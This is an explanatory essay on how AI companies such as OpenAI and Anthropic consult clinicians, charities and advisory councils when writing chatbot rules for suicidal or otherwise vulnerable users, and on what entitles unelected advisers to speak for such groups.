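# Who speaks for vulnerable users when AI companies write behaviour policy

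## What is being decided, and who claims to speak for the people affected?

A behaviour policy is an AI company's written rules for how its models should respond to users. One example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which covers the models behind ChatGPT. Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its own policy a constitution. Most of the rules concern ordinary matters such as tone, honesty and political neutrality. Some concern people whom a bad reply could seriously harm, such as someone in a suicidal crisis, a child, a person losing touch with reality, or a disabled person who relies on the tool every day. The companies take advice on these rules. Charities, psychiatrists, parents' groups and organisations of disabled people or psychiatric patients all say they know what such users need. These groups and professionals often contradict one another, and the users did not elect any of them.

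### From a written rule to a reply

The October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec* ranks instructions by how hard they are to override. Root rules hold in every conversation. System rules come next, and only OpenAI can change them. They are followed by defaults, which outside software developers or users can explicitly override, and then guidelines, which context alone can override. The material on suicide falls under two of these levels. The ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm is a root rule, and the same section requires the model to convey that help exists and to urge immediate help when someone is in imminent danger. The broader advice on mental-health conversations is a user-level default, under which the model should acknowledge the person's feelings, avoid diagnosis, offer crisis resources when appropriate, and "never change or quit the conversation". On a plain reading, an adult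 can ask ChatGPT for a different manner but cannot switch off the reminder that help exists, even if she has heard it many times. Updates in December 2025 and August 2026 dealt largely with teenagers, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules for suicidal adults.

A written behaviour policy does nothing by itself. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do, and names humans as its main audience. To turn a policy into replies, a company also needs examples of good replies, a way to score new ones, and a good deal of software around the model.

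OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how the company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, to the signs of suicidal thinking, psychosis or unhealthy attachment and to the replies it wants and does not want. Clinicians wrote ideal answers and rated the model's attempts, and OpenAI trained the model towards the desired behaviour. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward for an "appropriate" answer. Anthropic bases its definition of "appropriate" mostly on people's feedback about how Claude should act and on data it generates from its own thinking about Claude's ideal character. Its in-house experts advise on sensitive conversations.

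Scoring a model's replies against a written policy leaves room for judgement. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a Claude model to break Anthropic's constitution into 329 separately graded items, such as overstating certainty or giving excessively harsh feedback. They kept 89 for their experiments, had a language model grade candidate replies on each, and combined the grades into a weighted total. Then they trained three small open models on the highest-scoring replies. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, even though the constitution's text stayed the same. Anthropic's own training may work differently, but even when an adviser gets a sentence into the policy, someone else still decides how much it counts relative to the others. Gaebler and colleagues say that their method does not determine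 which priorities a model should reflect.

Other safeguards (specific protective behaviours or features) are separate from the model's training. Anthropic runs a classifier, a small model that scans conversations on Claude.ai for suicidal content and displays a banner with local helplines. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that go against its safety training. It has also routed conversations that show acute distress to a different model from the one the user picked. Since May 2026 ChatGPT has used safety summaries, short notes that carry signs of serious risk from one conversation into later ones for a limited time (OpenAI, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, 2026). A charity that comments only on the wording of a reply may never see these safeguards, although a user might care more about the safety summary than about the wording.

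Even with these measures, the model sometimes fails to respond appropriately. In tests that Anthropic published in late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of longer conversations about suicide and self-harm. These percentages measure how often the model met the company's own standard for a good reply, and the outside advisers are arguing about what that standard should be.

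### What "vulnerable" means, and why people dispute it

Here, a group of users is vulnerable if a given reply is more likely to hurt them than to hurt other people, if it would hurt them more, or if they have fewer ways to protect themselves. The cause may be the person's state, such as mania, or a flaw in the product. For example, *Which Humans?* (Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues, 2025) points out that facial recognition often performs poorly on brown and Black faces, and that police use of it has led to wrongful arrests. Vulnerability can also come and go, so an adult who is in danger one night may be an ordinary user a few days later.

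Anthropic and OpenAI both consider teenagers vulnerable, but they have opposite policies on admitting them. Anthropic considers younger users at heightened risk from chatbots, so it bars everyone under 18 from Claude.ai. OpenAI admits teenagers and gives its model extra rules for them. The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft of those rules. Anthropic's ban protects teenagers from Claude's mistakes but also denies them any benefit Claude might have offered.

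The difficulty is greater with adults, because a company can use the label "vulnerable" to justify ignoring what a person asks for. One example in the *Model Spec* has a user who has not slept for two nights, feels close to universal truths and wants the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. The approved reply lists no flights and instead suggests rest and a talk with a professional or a loved one. There is a good case for that reply, because people in a manic episode can spend money and take risks that they bitterly regret, and a tool that takes every request at face value fails them when they need to be slowed down. But an adult asked for ordinary, lawful information and a program withheld it because of a few sentences, which is also a good case against the reply. The label is hard to shed too, since once a company has classed someone as vulnerable, her complaint about the safeguard can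 look like another symptom.

Detection makes this worse, since many of the people who trigger a safeguard will not be in the group. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Suppose, for illustration, that a detector catches 90% of these users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 people at risk, along with 9,985 who are not. Only about one in eight flagged users would be at risk. A discreet banner would do the other seven very little harm, but a phone call to their mother would do them a lot.

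### An adult tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts

An adult might tell a general-purpose chatbot, in the middle of a conversation, that she has been thinking about killing herself, without mentioning a plan or asking about methods. The developer has to decide in advance what happens next, and has four broad options.

The model can show her a crisis line. This is quick and easy, and it directs her to a trained person through 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, or an international directory elsewhere. Or the model can keep talking with her. Anthropic's protocol for suicidal users has Claude remain supportive while encouraging human contact, on the grounds that being less isolated and feeling heard help to stabilise a crisis. But each further exchange is another chance for a bad reply, and she may come to rely on the chatbot instead of people.

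There is a case for ending the topic, even though doing so looks callous and the *Model Spec* counts a change of subject as a violation. A company that insists its product is not a therapist could reasonably hold that the product should not act like one, especially with someone whose life may depend on the answer.

The last option is to alert someone else. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes one version for adults. A user can opt in by naming another adult in the settings, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring later detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff aim to review the case in under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message giving the general reason, without any of the conversation. Another developer could adopt a very different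 policy, such as turning alerts on for everybody or sending them to the emergency services.

In practice the options combine. OpenAI's sample reply to an American user who says he might kill himself expresses sympathy, suggests talking to someone he trusts and gives two crisis numbers. OpenAI treats a reply that only says it isn't a therapist and gives a number as a violation. The arguments therefore tend to be about details, such as how soon the number appears, whether the person may refuse it, and how sure the company must be before it tells a third party. Clinicians and people who have been through a suicidal crisis do not always want the same thing.

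### Five kinds of claimant

Professional charities, such as Samaritans, serve or campaign for a group whose members mostly do not run them. A charity that answers calls can know what happens after an AI gives someone a helpline number, including how long callers wait, how they start the conversation and why some hang up. Few psychiatrists see this, and users see only their own calls. But a charity that runs a helpline also has reason to view helplines favourably.

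Clinicians and researchers can compare many cases and know what earlier treatments did. They also know things that a person in crisis would struggle to report. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic, told the American broadcaster NPR that people seriously considering suicide believe they are a burden on others. She argued that this is a reason to doubt they will sign up a trusted contact when a chatbot suggests it (*ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis*, 2026). But clinicians sometimes disagree, so a developer that decides to follow them must still choose which ones. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether replies were desirable or undesirable, they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

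Family organisations are made up of parents, partners and other carers, who know the vulnerable person in daily life. They may remember what changed in the week before a suicide attempt, and they can say whether anyone would have been awake to see a message at two in the morning. They cannot know what the person deliberately hid from them. For some people, the family is part of the problem, and alerting a relative would make things worse.

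Self-advocacy groups are led by, and mostly made up of, people who have the condition or have been in the situation themselves. They bring lived experience, which *Towards Experience-Centered AI* (Gautam, Chandra and colleagues, 2025) describes as a view from inside. Someone who has received a helpline number in the middle of a confession knows how it felt and what she did next. A group can also compare such accounts to see whether one person's bad experience is part of a pattern. The standard objection is that this kind of knowledge lacks scientific rigour and does not generalise well beyond the person who has it. Gautam and colleagues answer that it complements data and can expose harms that the data miss. That seems right, but a developer would still not know how many members' accounts should outweigh a trial.

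The great majority of vulnerable users probably belong to no organised group. They know why they opened a chatbot instead of ringing someone. Some have never told another person about their suicidal thoughts, so no clinic, charity or peer group has heard from them. The developer learns their views from ratings, complaints and conversation logs, which it collects and interprets itself. In effect the company becomes their spokesperson, and it has a commercial interest in what it concludes they want.

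In practice, advice seldom comes from only one of these sources. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside heads Now Matters Now, a suicide prevention charity that runs peer-support groups. In 2026, she and her colleagues held focus groups with people from these groups, who had suicidal thoughts or had survived attempts, about their use of chatbots. By Whiteside's account, they liked the idea of choosing a trusted contact in advance, while thinking clearly. This goes some way towards reconciling protection with respect for people's wishes, because they choose the protection themselves. But they described the contact as someone they could reach out to. OpenAI's feature also lets the company reach that person, and Whiteside's summary does not make clear whether the participants wanted that too.

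### One default for everyone

A town's crisis service faces the same choice of advisers, but with less at stake. If it takes poor advice, its staff hear callers hang up, and the next town's service may do things differently, so the two can compare results. A worker on the phone can also drop the script when it plainly isn't helping. ChatGPT's default reply, however, goes out everywhere at once. NPR, using OpenAI's figures, estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with it, so a phrase that puts off one in a hundred of them would put off more than ten thousand people a week.

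Local adaptation helps only a little. ChatGPT can show a British user a British phone number, but OpenAI has promised that localisation in its own products will not override anything above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. The advice on mental-health conversations is above that level, so the same default applies in Japan as in the United States, whatever a Japanese self-advocacy group might prefer. Mihalcea and colleagues write that the wish to scale can conflict with solutions built around a community, and they list this among the main difficulties of involving affected people in design. OpenAI does consult clinicians who have practised in 60 countries, and it has an advisory council on well-being, but it still has to settle on one default.

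A developer's size also has advantages, because it can try two wordings on large numbers of people and correct a mistake within weeks, whereas a bad local service might carry on for years. If the company measured the right thing, it would matter less whom it had listened to at the start. But the headline result OpenAI published in October 2025 was a 65% to 80% fall in replies that did not fully comply with its own taxonomies. Outside experts had reviewed the definitions behind that measure, but the score would not have revealed a mistake they shared with the company.

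## Whom do AI companies consult now, and how much influence does their advice have?

OpenAI chooses the outsiders who review its definitions, mostly clinicians and academic researchers. Two standing groups advise it on mental health. The Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a small panel, discusses broad questions with the company. The Global Physician Network, a few hundred doctors and psychologists, does much of the detailed work on ChatGPT's replies. Neither group can veto OpenAI's decisions. In January 2026 the council reportedly opposed a planned product, with no member in favour, and OpenAI continued preparing it.

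### OpenAI's Expert Council

OpenAI began talking informally with many of the future members of its well-being council in 2025, while it was designing parental controls. It then looked for more people in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction, and announced the council on 14 October. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes no open call for applications and no nominations by charities or patients' groups, so OpenAI appears to have chosen the members itself.

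The council started with eight members. David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital studies how social media affects young people. Mathilde Cerioli is chief scientific officer of everyone.AI, a nonprofit that teaches people about AI's risks and benefits for children. Munmun De Choudhury, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, works on online technology and mental health, and David Mohr of Northwestern University studies how technology can help treat depression and anxiety. Tracy Dennis-Tiwary, a psychologist at Hunter College, creates digital games for mental health. Robert Ross is a former paediatrician who ran The California Endowment, a health foundation, and had already advised a commission on OpenAI's nonprofit work. Sara Johansen is a psychiatrist at Stanford, and Andrew Przybylski studies human behaviour and technology at Oxford.

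By June 2026 the same page listed only six members. Johansen and Przybylski had gone, and OpenAI had kept the original date and added no note about the change. Johansen now works for OpenAI. The company's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026), published in August, quotes her as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. The membership page gives no reason for Przybylski's departure. Hiring Johansen may well have given the council's ideas more weight inside OpenAI, since a former member now leads work on the policy. But the council also lost an outside critic, and its six remaining members know that advising the company can lead to a job there.

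OpenAI does not present any member of its wellness council as a person with lived experience of a suicidal crisis, psychosis or disability, or as the delegate of a self-advocacy group. Some members may have such experience and keep it private, as clinicians often do, but nobody in those groups asked them to speak on the groups' behalf. The council also launched without a suicide prevention expert, according to Ars Technica's report *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*, although experts in the field had already asked to be consulted. OpenAI can partly answer this criticism because the clinicians who work on its models' behaviour include people from crisis intervention.

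The council's job is to advise OpenAI, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. It began with an in-person session where members met the OpenAI teams they would advise, and the company promised regular check-ins and meetings. Some of the first discussions were about what well-being is and how ChatGPT might improve people's lives. These topics are reasonable, but they are also comfortable for OpenAI, which sets the agenda.

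OpenAI's clearest example of influence predates the formal launch. Individual members helped it decide which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager seems to be in distress. OpenAI says their feedback shaped the tone of these messages so that they would feel caring to both the teenager and the family. The tone matters to parents who receive the messages, but both decisions were about how to introduce the controls and alerts, not whether to introduce them.

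OpenAI has been open about keeping the final decisions for itself. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) says that the council will advise on product, research and policy decisions while the company "remains accountable for the choices we make". There is a good case for this, because the council's members do not run the product, cannot see everything that the staff see and will not be the defendants if something goes wrong. A veto would also give OpenAI someone else to blame. But OpenAI can accept responsibility without giving users, or even the council, any means of holding it to account. Neither announcement mentions whether members are paid, how long they serve, whether OpenAI will publish their advice or whether it has to respond to them.

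### The Global Physician Network

The network began with general medicine. Its members worked on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI systems handle health questions, before the company consulted them on mental health. By OpenAI's count, the network had more than 250 physicians in September 2025. More than 90 of them, in 30 countries, had contributed to research on mental-health conversations. The company was also recruiting others who knew about eating disorders, substance use and adolescent health. By late October the network had nearly 300 physicians and psychologists, more than 170 of whom had worked on mental health.

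In May 2026 OpenAI described the network as more than 260 licensed physicians. In August it wrote that it works with "more than 260 mental health experts". If these are the same people, the second description overstates their specialisation, because the network has included paediatricians and general practitioners. A family doctor may see many suicidal patients, but readers could easily think that 260 psychiatrists and psychologists had checked ChatGPT's replies.

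Besides writing and rating replies for the October 2025 update, clinicians could give OpenAI general guidance on its approach, but the company did not publish how many gave it. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies in serious mental-health situations and compared the new GPT-5 model with earlier ones. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new model than from GPT-4o, depending on the category. Their review is a more direct check than an automated grader's score because people with clinical experience read the replies.

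The clinicians have less say over which problems OpenAI works on. In the five-step process the company describes, it maps possible harms and begins to measure them before it asks outside experts to review its definitions and policies. It then retrains the model and changes the product, and finally measures again. For example, OpenAI had already chosen psychosis and mania as an early focus when the clinicians "validated" the choice. The real process may be less orderly, and a clinician who gives general guidance can presumably raise anything. But it is much easier to correct a definition in front of you than to notice that a harm is missing from the list, particularly one that patients seldom mention to their doctors.

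Even so, the network probably affects more conversations than the council does, because OpenAI can use a clinician's ideal reply as an example of what it wants from the model, while a council member's advice in a meeting may lead to nothing. Disagreements among the clinicians limit that influence, because OpenAI has not explained whose view prevails. If its staff settle such cases, the company makes the decision itself when expert advice is least clear.

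OpenAI has since made some of its expert-informed standards public. Its *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents an open benchmark, or standard test, that the company developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. The test covers ordinary stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, and the announcement includes a section on users' own perspectives. An open benchmark is an improvement on private ratings because charities and self-advocacy groups can examine and challenge it, although they can do so only after the standard is finished.

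### Why the companies turn to clinicians

OpenAI says it wants its systems "grounded in clinical understanding and best practices", and that a standing network lets it find the right specialist quickly. These are good reasons to consult clinicians. A company can check a medical licence in minutes, while it may take months to find out whether an advocacy group speaks for anyone beyond its most active members. Clinicians are used to applying written criteria to difficult cases, which is similar to rating a model's replies. They are also trained to hear about suicide all day, while reading hundreds of suicidal conversations could seriously harm people who were recently in crisis.

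Legal risk is probably a reason too, although OpenAI does not give it as one. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes OpenAI's work with the council and the network, then discusses a group of mental-health lawsuits that a court had just combined into one proceeding in California. A company facing such lawsuits will find it easier to defend a safeguard that psychiatrists recommended than one from a patients' group, whatever the merits of each.

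This is a strong case for having clinicians judge whether a reply is clinically sound, and a weaker one for having them decide other parts of behaviour policy. A psychiatrist can estimate how often an alert to a relative would prevent a suicide attempt, but medical training does not settle whether an adult should be free to refuse the alert, because that is a question about rights. Doctors and patients also have different things to lose. A doctor who recommends too little protection may have to live with a patient's death, while the harm from too much protection falls mostly on the patient.

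OpenAI seems to accept part of this argument, at least for young people. In August 2026 it announced work with the American Psychological Association (APA), the main US professional body for psychologists, and wrote that it was essential for the work to be shaped by "those with lived experience, not based on assumptions". The two organisations had already held a meeting that included youth representatives, and they plan to bring together teenagers, families, clinicians and school psychologists. This is a clear commitment to ask the people affected, but a professional association will help decide which of them to ask, and the announcement contains no similar commitment to adults in crisis.

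### The dispute over "adult mode"

On 14 October 2025, hours after OpenAI introduced the council, its chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says that he had not warned his staff. Altman argued that OpenAI should treat adults like adults. "We are not the elected moral police of the world," he wrote. The company planned to launch the feature, later known as adult mode, in December, then postponed the launch to the first quarter of 2026.

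OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January. The members feared that erotic conversations would make some users emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, and that minors would get around the age checks. One member mentioned users who had killed themselves after becoming intensely attached to the chatbot, and warned that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder calls this a unanimous vote at one point and at another says only that the members pushed back. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which draws on the same investigation, describes a unanimous warning from a group of eight. There may have been no formal vote, but one would hardly have mattered, because OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead despite their concerns.

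None of this was public at the time. In late February, OpenAI wrote that it was working closely with experts from the council on the trusted contact feature, but did not mention the disagreement. At the start of March, it postponed adult mode again so that it could "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". It also said that internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to the delay, and that it still planned to release adult mode.

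The *Journal* then published its investigation, which revealed the council's warning and reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at one point misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that error rate could have given as many as 12 million of them access to erotic chats. OpenAI replied that the system performed to industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. It also planned to restrict adult mode to text, without erotic images, audio or video.

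Later in March the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI said it wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The feature had not appeared by September, when the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that OpenAI had set no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests.

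The council got the outcome it wanted, at least for now, but it is hard to tell how much its opposition contributed. Engineers had found that models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios, which were difficult to filter out. Some employees doubted that the project fitted OpenAI's mission. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for what they saw as a "relatively small upside", and The Next Web suggests that this may have been decisive. But the research OpenAI says it needs is about emotional attachment, which is what worried the council. The first delay, in March, came before the *Journal*'s story, so publicity can't explain it, though it may have helped to make the delay indefinite. The safest conclusion is that the council's opposition did not stop the project by itself in January, and that it may have counted for more once other people had reasons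 to stop.

There is also a case for overriding the council. Erotica is legal for adults in many countries, and a panel drawn largely from health research and child development tends to notice the dangers first. None of the eight members was there to represent adults who wanted the feature. Altman's remark about the moral police applies to the council too, since nobody elected its members either. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among people who usually disagree, because OpenAI chose them from neighbouring fields. The warning about minors is harder to dismiss, though, because minors would have borne the risk of a product meant for adults.

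The public also learned of the council's approval and its disapproval from different sources. When OpenAI launched Trusted Contact in May 2026, it said that the council, the network and the APA had informed the feature, and it quoted De Choudhury's praise for it, which may well have been deserved. But a newspaper investigation revealed the council's opposition to adult mode. The council's view of other products is unknown. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) credits "expert input" without naming the council, so a parent cannot tell whether its members supported the product, objected to it or never saw it.

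### Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character.AI

Anthropic works partly through other organisations. In December 2025 it said it had begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which was bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who had coped with suicidal thoughts to advise on Claude's replies. For adults in crisis, this comes closer to consulting people with lived experience than OpenAI's council does. However, the association chooses the participants, and Anthropic did not promise to publish their advice or respond to it. Another partner, ThroughLine, supplies the directory of helplines that Claude.ai displays, so its role is more to provide a service than to represent users. Anthropic also asked outside experts to comment on its constitution, and said in January 2026 that it would probably consult people in law, philosophy, theology and psychology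 on later versions.

Google consulted specialists in child safety and development when it opened Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, to teenagers in 2023. It also took advice from the Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose members include Google and other technology companies. A parent weighing the institute's advice would want to know that its members pay it fees, though this does not make the advice wrong.

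Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s, citing feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. It also promised to set up and fund an independent nonprofit called the AI Safety Lab. Such a body's independence depends on whether the company can cut its funding after an unwelcome finding.

Meta has taken advice from online-safety organisations since 2009. Its Oversight Board has far more power than any of the advisers described so far. Meta created the board to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, and the board's rulings on individual posts are binding. Meta can reject the board's broader policy recommendations but must respond to them publicly within 60 days. The board was not originally set up to review chatbot replies, but it shows that a company can commit to answering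 its advisers publicly and still make the final decision on policy.

Some outside scrutiny comes after the companies have written their policies. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation of 77 model variants from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic. OpenAI and Anthropic made the simulations more realistic by sharing anonymised information about how people use their chatbots for mental-health support. Newer models responded much better to an obvious crisis but sometimes handled creative writing and roleplay about suicide poorly. This kind of testing can expose a failure that a company would prefer to keep quiet, but simulated users cannot object to the standard used to judge the replies.

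### The terms on which advisers work

OpenAI has published formal terms for a different group of outsiders. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes how four technical organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. The assessors need some of these rules because they see confidential systems, which an advisory council may not see. But a council can also have disputes and conflicts of interest. A cooling-off rule could apply to a member who wants to take a job at OpenAI, and a publication rule could have let the council explain its objection to adult mode in its own words.

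| Arrangement | Who takes part | Stage | Power | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Expert Council | Researchers and doctors whom OpenAI chose | Product planning and design | Advice only | Members' names, broad topics and selected quotations |
| OpenAI's Global Physician Network | A few hundred clinicians | Review of definitions, training and testing | Replies and ratings inform the model; OpenAI sets the tasks | Size, tasks and overall results |
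| OpenAI's work with the APA | A professional body, with plans to include teenagers and families | Draft rules for teenagers; later guidance and resources | Advice only | Areas of work and general plans |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Four technical organisations | Testing of models and safeguards | Independent assessment | Protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication |
| Anthropic's work with the suicide prevention association | Clinicians, researchers and people with lived experience | Guidance on Claude's replies | Advice only | The partnership and its purpose |
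| Meta's Oversight Board | Board members from outside Meta | After a decision about a post | Binding on individual posts; advisory on policy | Published rulings and Meta's public responses |

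## What entitles an unelected spokesperson to speak for a group?

In 2000 *The Economist* asked, "Who elected Oxfam?" Protesters and charities had recently shut down trade talks in Seattle, and the magazine objected that these groups claimed to act for the world's poor, who had never voted for them. Users have not elected any of the charities, clinicians or council members that AI companies consult, either. Political theorists disagree about how much that matters.

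### Authorisation and accountability

On the standard view, a representative needs authorisation, meaning that the people she represents approve her in advance, and accountability, meaning that they can question, punish or remove her afterwards. Elections provide both. The political theorist Laura Montanaro notes in *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* that most such accounts treat speaking for others without these formal ties as undemocratic, whatever good it achieves. The requirement is meant to make representatives answer for their mistakes. A legislator who misjudges her voters can lose her seat, but a charity that persuades a developer to alert users' relatives by default loses nothing if the wrong relative reads the message.

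An election needs a list of voters. In *Democracy within, justice without* (2022), the Stanford philosopher Wendy Salkin describes four features that make representation more formal: a regular procedure for choosing the representative, a clear membership, reliable ways to sanction or remove the representative, and written rules for the job. Adults who tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts have none of these. Nobody knows who they all are, and a register of them would be dangerous.

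Elected politicians don't provide the missing representation. A vote is an imprecise way to express a view, as Montanaro points out in *Who Elected Oxfam?* (2018), because it has to cover everything in a party's platform. Few people choose a legislator for her views on an issue as narrow as helpline numbers. Some groups, such as Salkin's example of people on sex offender registers, are also so unpopular that defending them could end a politician's career. If only elected spokespersons can represent anyone, these people mostly go unrepresented, and a developer could conclude that it need not listen to anybody in particular.

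### Representation as a claim

The political theorist Michael Saward, in *The Representative Claim* (2006), treats representation as a claim someone makes rather than a fact produced by an election. A legislator claims to stand for her district, and a charity may claim to stand for people in crisis. Saward also distinguishes the maker of a claim from its subject, the person or group that the maker presents as the representative. A developer can therefore claim that a charity represents people in crisis even if the charity has never claimed to.

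Saward argues in *Making Representations* that a claim to speak for a group gains democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. This idea is appealing because it lets the people concerned judge the claim, instead of theorists or companies. But people cannot accept or reject a claim they have never heard of. Most suicidal adults will not know which charity advised the company whose chatbot they use, so the developer cannot infer from their silence whether they accept that charity as their representative.

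Montanaro draws a distinction that is easier to check, between the people a spokesperson says she represents (the claimed constituency) and the people who can actually approve her or call her to account (the authorising constituency). Her example is the singer Bono, who claims to represent Africans suffering from poverty and disease, but whose authority comes from the more than seven million members of ONE, the campaign he co-founded. If few of those members are Africans in poverty, he is authorised mostly by people other than those he claims to represent. Montanaro thinks he may still do those he claims to represent some good, though not in a recognisably democratic way.

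A developer could ask a suicide prevention charity who can dismiss its chief executive. Often it will be a board of trustees, with donors and public funders having indirect influence. If people who have been suicidal sit on that board, the group the charity answers to overlaps with the group it speaks for, but only slightly if they hold one seat in twelve.

Montanaro's second question is how a self-appointed representative affects democracy. Such a representative can help by bringing in people whom decision-makers have ignored, or do harm by adding another voice for people who already have plenty. She bases this on a principle common to most democratic theories, that people should have some say in collective decisions that may affect them. But good effects do not make up for a lack of control. She recommends particular caution in judging the effects when the claimed constituency cannot express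 disapproval. That caution makes sense here because the developer and the charity would be assessing their own work.

### How an audience creates a representative

Saward and Montanaro give much of their attention to the person who claims to speak, while Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, pays more attention to the listeners. On Salkin's account, someone becomes an informal representative when and because an audience treats them as speaking or acting for a group, which she calls audience conferral. The representative need not want the role, know that they have it or have the group's approval.

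An audience makes someone a group's spokesperson through four kinds of action. It may attribute her statements to the group, treat her as a credible source on what the members value or prefer, rely on her testimony to understand what they want, or invite her to stand in for them where their interests are at stake. One of these can be enough, but the more of them an audience performs, the surer an observer can be that it has created a representative.

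An audience can make someone a spokesperson even when it is badly mistaken about her. In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives* (2021), Salkin imagines Ambor, a student who grew up in Jamaica and whose white classmates ask her to explain what growing up Black in America is like. They have no excuse, because they know where she is from, but she still gains the power to shape what they believe about Black American students. The role can also be hard to give up. Townsend and Lupin discuss people whom others keep treating as spokespersons even though the group does not accept them and they themselves keep protesting.

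Salkin says her account only describes a power that audiences already have. This is her reply to the obvious objection that it gives audiences too much power, because the group should decide who speaks for it. AI companies plainly do have this power. OpenAI decides who comes to its meetings, whatever anyone thinks about who ought to be there.

Audiences can abuse that power. During the Montgomery bus boycott, the city's mayor met three little-known Black ministers from outside Martin Luther King's organisation. The city then announced that "prominent" ministers had agreed to a settlement that kept the front seats for white passengers. Salkin does not count this as conferral, because the mayor did not sincerely believe that the three men spoke for the boycotters. He wanted others to believe it so that he could stop negotiating with King. A developer that searches for an agreeable charity and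 then advertises its approval does something similar.

Most audiences seek out a spokesperson for less cynical reasons. Salkin accepts that an audience may want to learn about a group or include its members' views in a decision. She objects to seeking out a spokesperson to look concerned, to avoid dealing with the group directly, or to justify what the audience already does. A company may well have both good and bad motives, and may not know which of them led it to seek out a spokesperson.

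### One charity and the crisis reply

Suppose a developer is deciding what its model should do when an adult mentions suicidal thoughts without a plan, and it asks one suicide prevention charity for advice. The charity runs a helpline, and its staff recommend showing the number every time, with no way for the user to switch it off.

The invitation is already one of Salkin's four actions. The developer performs another when it treats the charity as a credible source on what suicidal adults want, and a third when it bases the draft policy on the charity's answers. If it then announces that people in crisis helped shape the safeguard, it performs the fourth by attributing the charity's opinion to them. The developer has then helped make the charity the representative it cites. Other companies may consult the same charity because the first one did, and Salkin warns that this habit can lead them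 to repeat an error and exclude new voices.

According to Salkin's summary of *Speaking for Others*, an audience may treat someone as speaking for a group in a given context only after concluding that four conditions hold. It must be reasonable to believe that the person has the necessary knowledge. She must be willing to speak for the group. She must have the group's authorisation, or be someone who would have it. And there must be no presumption against treating her as its spokesperson, or the audience must have good grounds for setting that presumption aside.

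The charity's staff know what happens when people ring its helpline, but much less about adults who opened a chatbot because they did not want to ring anyone. It is reasonable to consult the staff about whether a caller will get through at three in the morning. But running a helpline is poor preparation for deciding whether an adult should be able to refuse the number.

The developer would have to ask whether an organisation is willing to speak for people, since it may have agreed only to give advice. Many organisations avoid speaking for others. The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein's *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014) cites a survey of non-governmental organisations (NGOs) in which fewer than 10% claimed to be "speaking for" the global South or its NGOs. A charity might gladly explain how helplines work but be alarmed if a press release presented it as the voice of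 suicidal adults.

The charity probably lacks authorisation. Someone who rings its helpline wants help that night and has not endorsed its policy on chatbots. Even a formal vote would be limited evidence of authorisation. In a variant of Salkin's classroom example, Ambor is the elected president of the Black Student Association. Her election is good evidence that the association's voting members want her to represent them, but some Black students may not have joined, and members who chose her to run the association may not want her to speak for them in seminars. A charity whose service users elect part of its board would be in much the same position. Salkin also allows for authorisation that a group *would* give, so the developer could try to find out, rather than guess, whether suicidal adults would accept this charity as their spokesperson.

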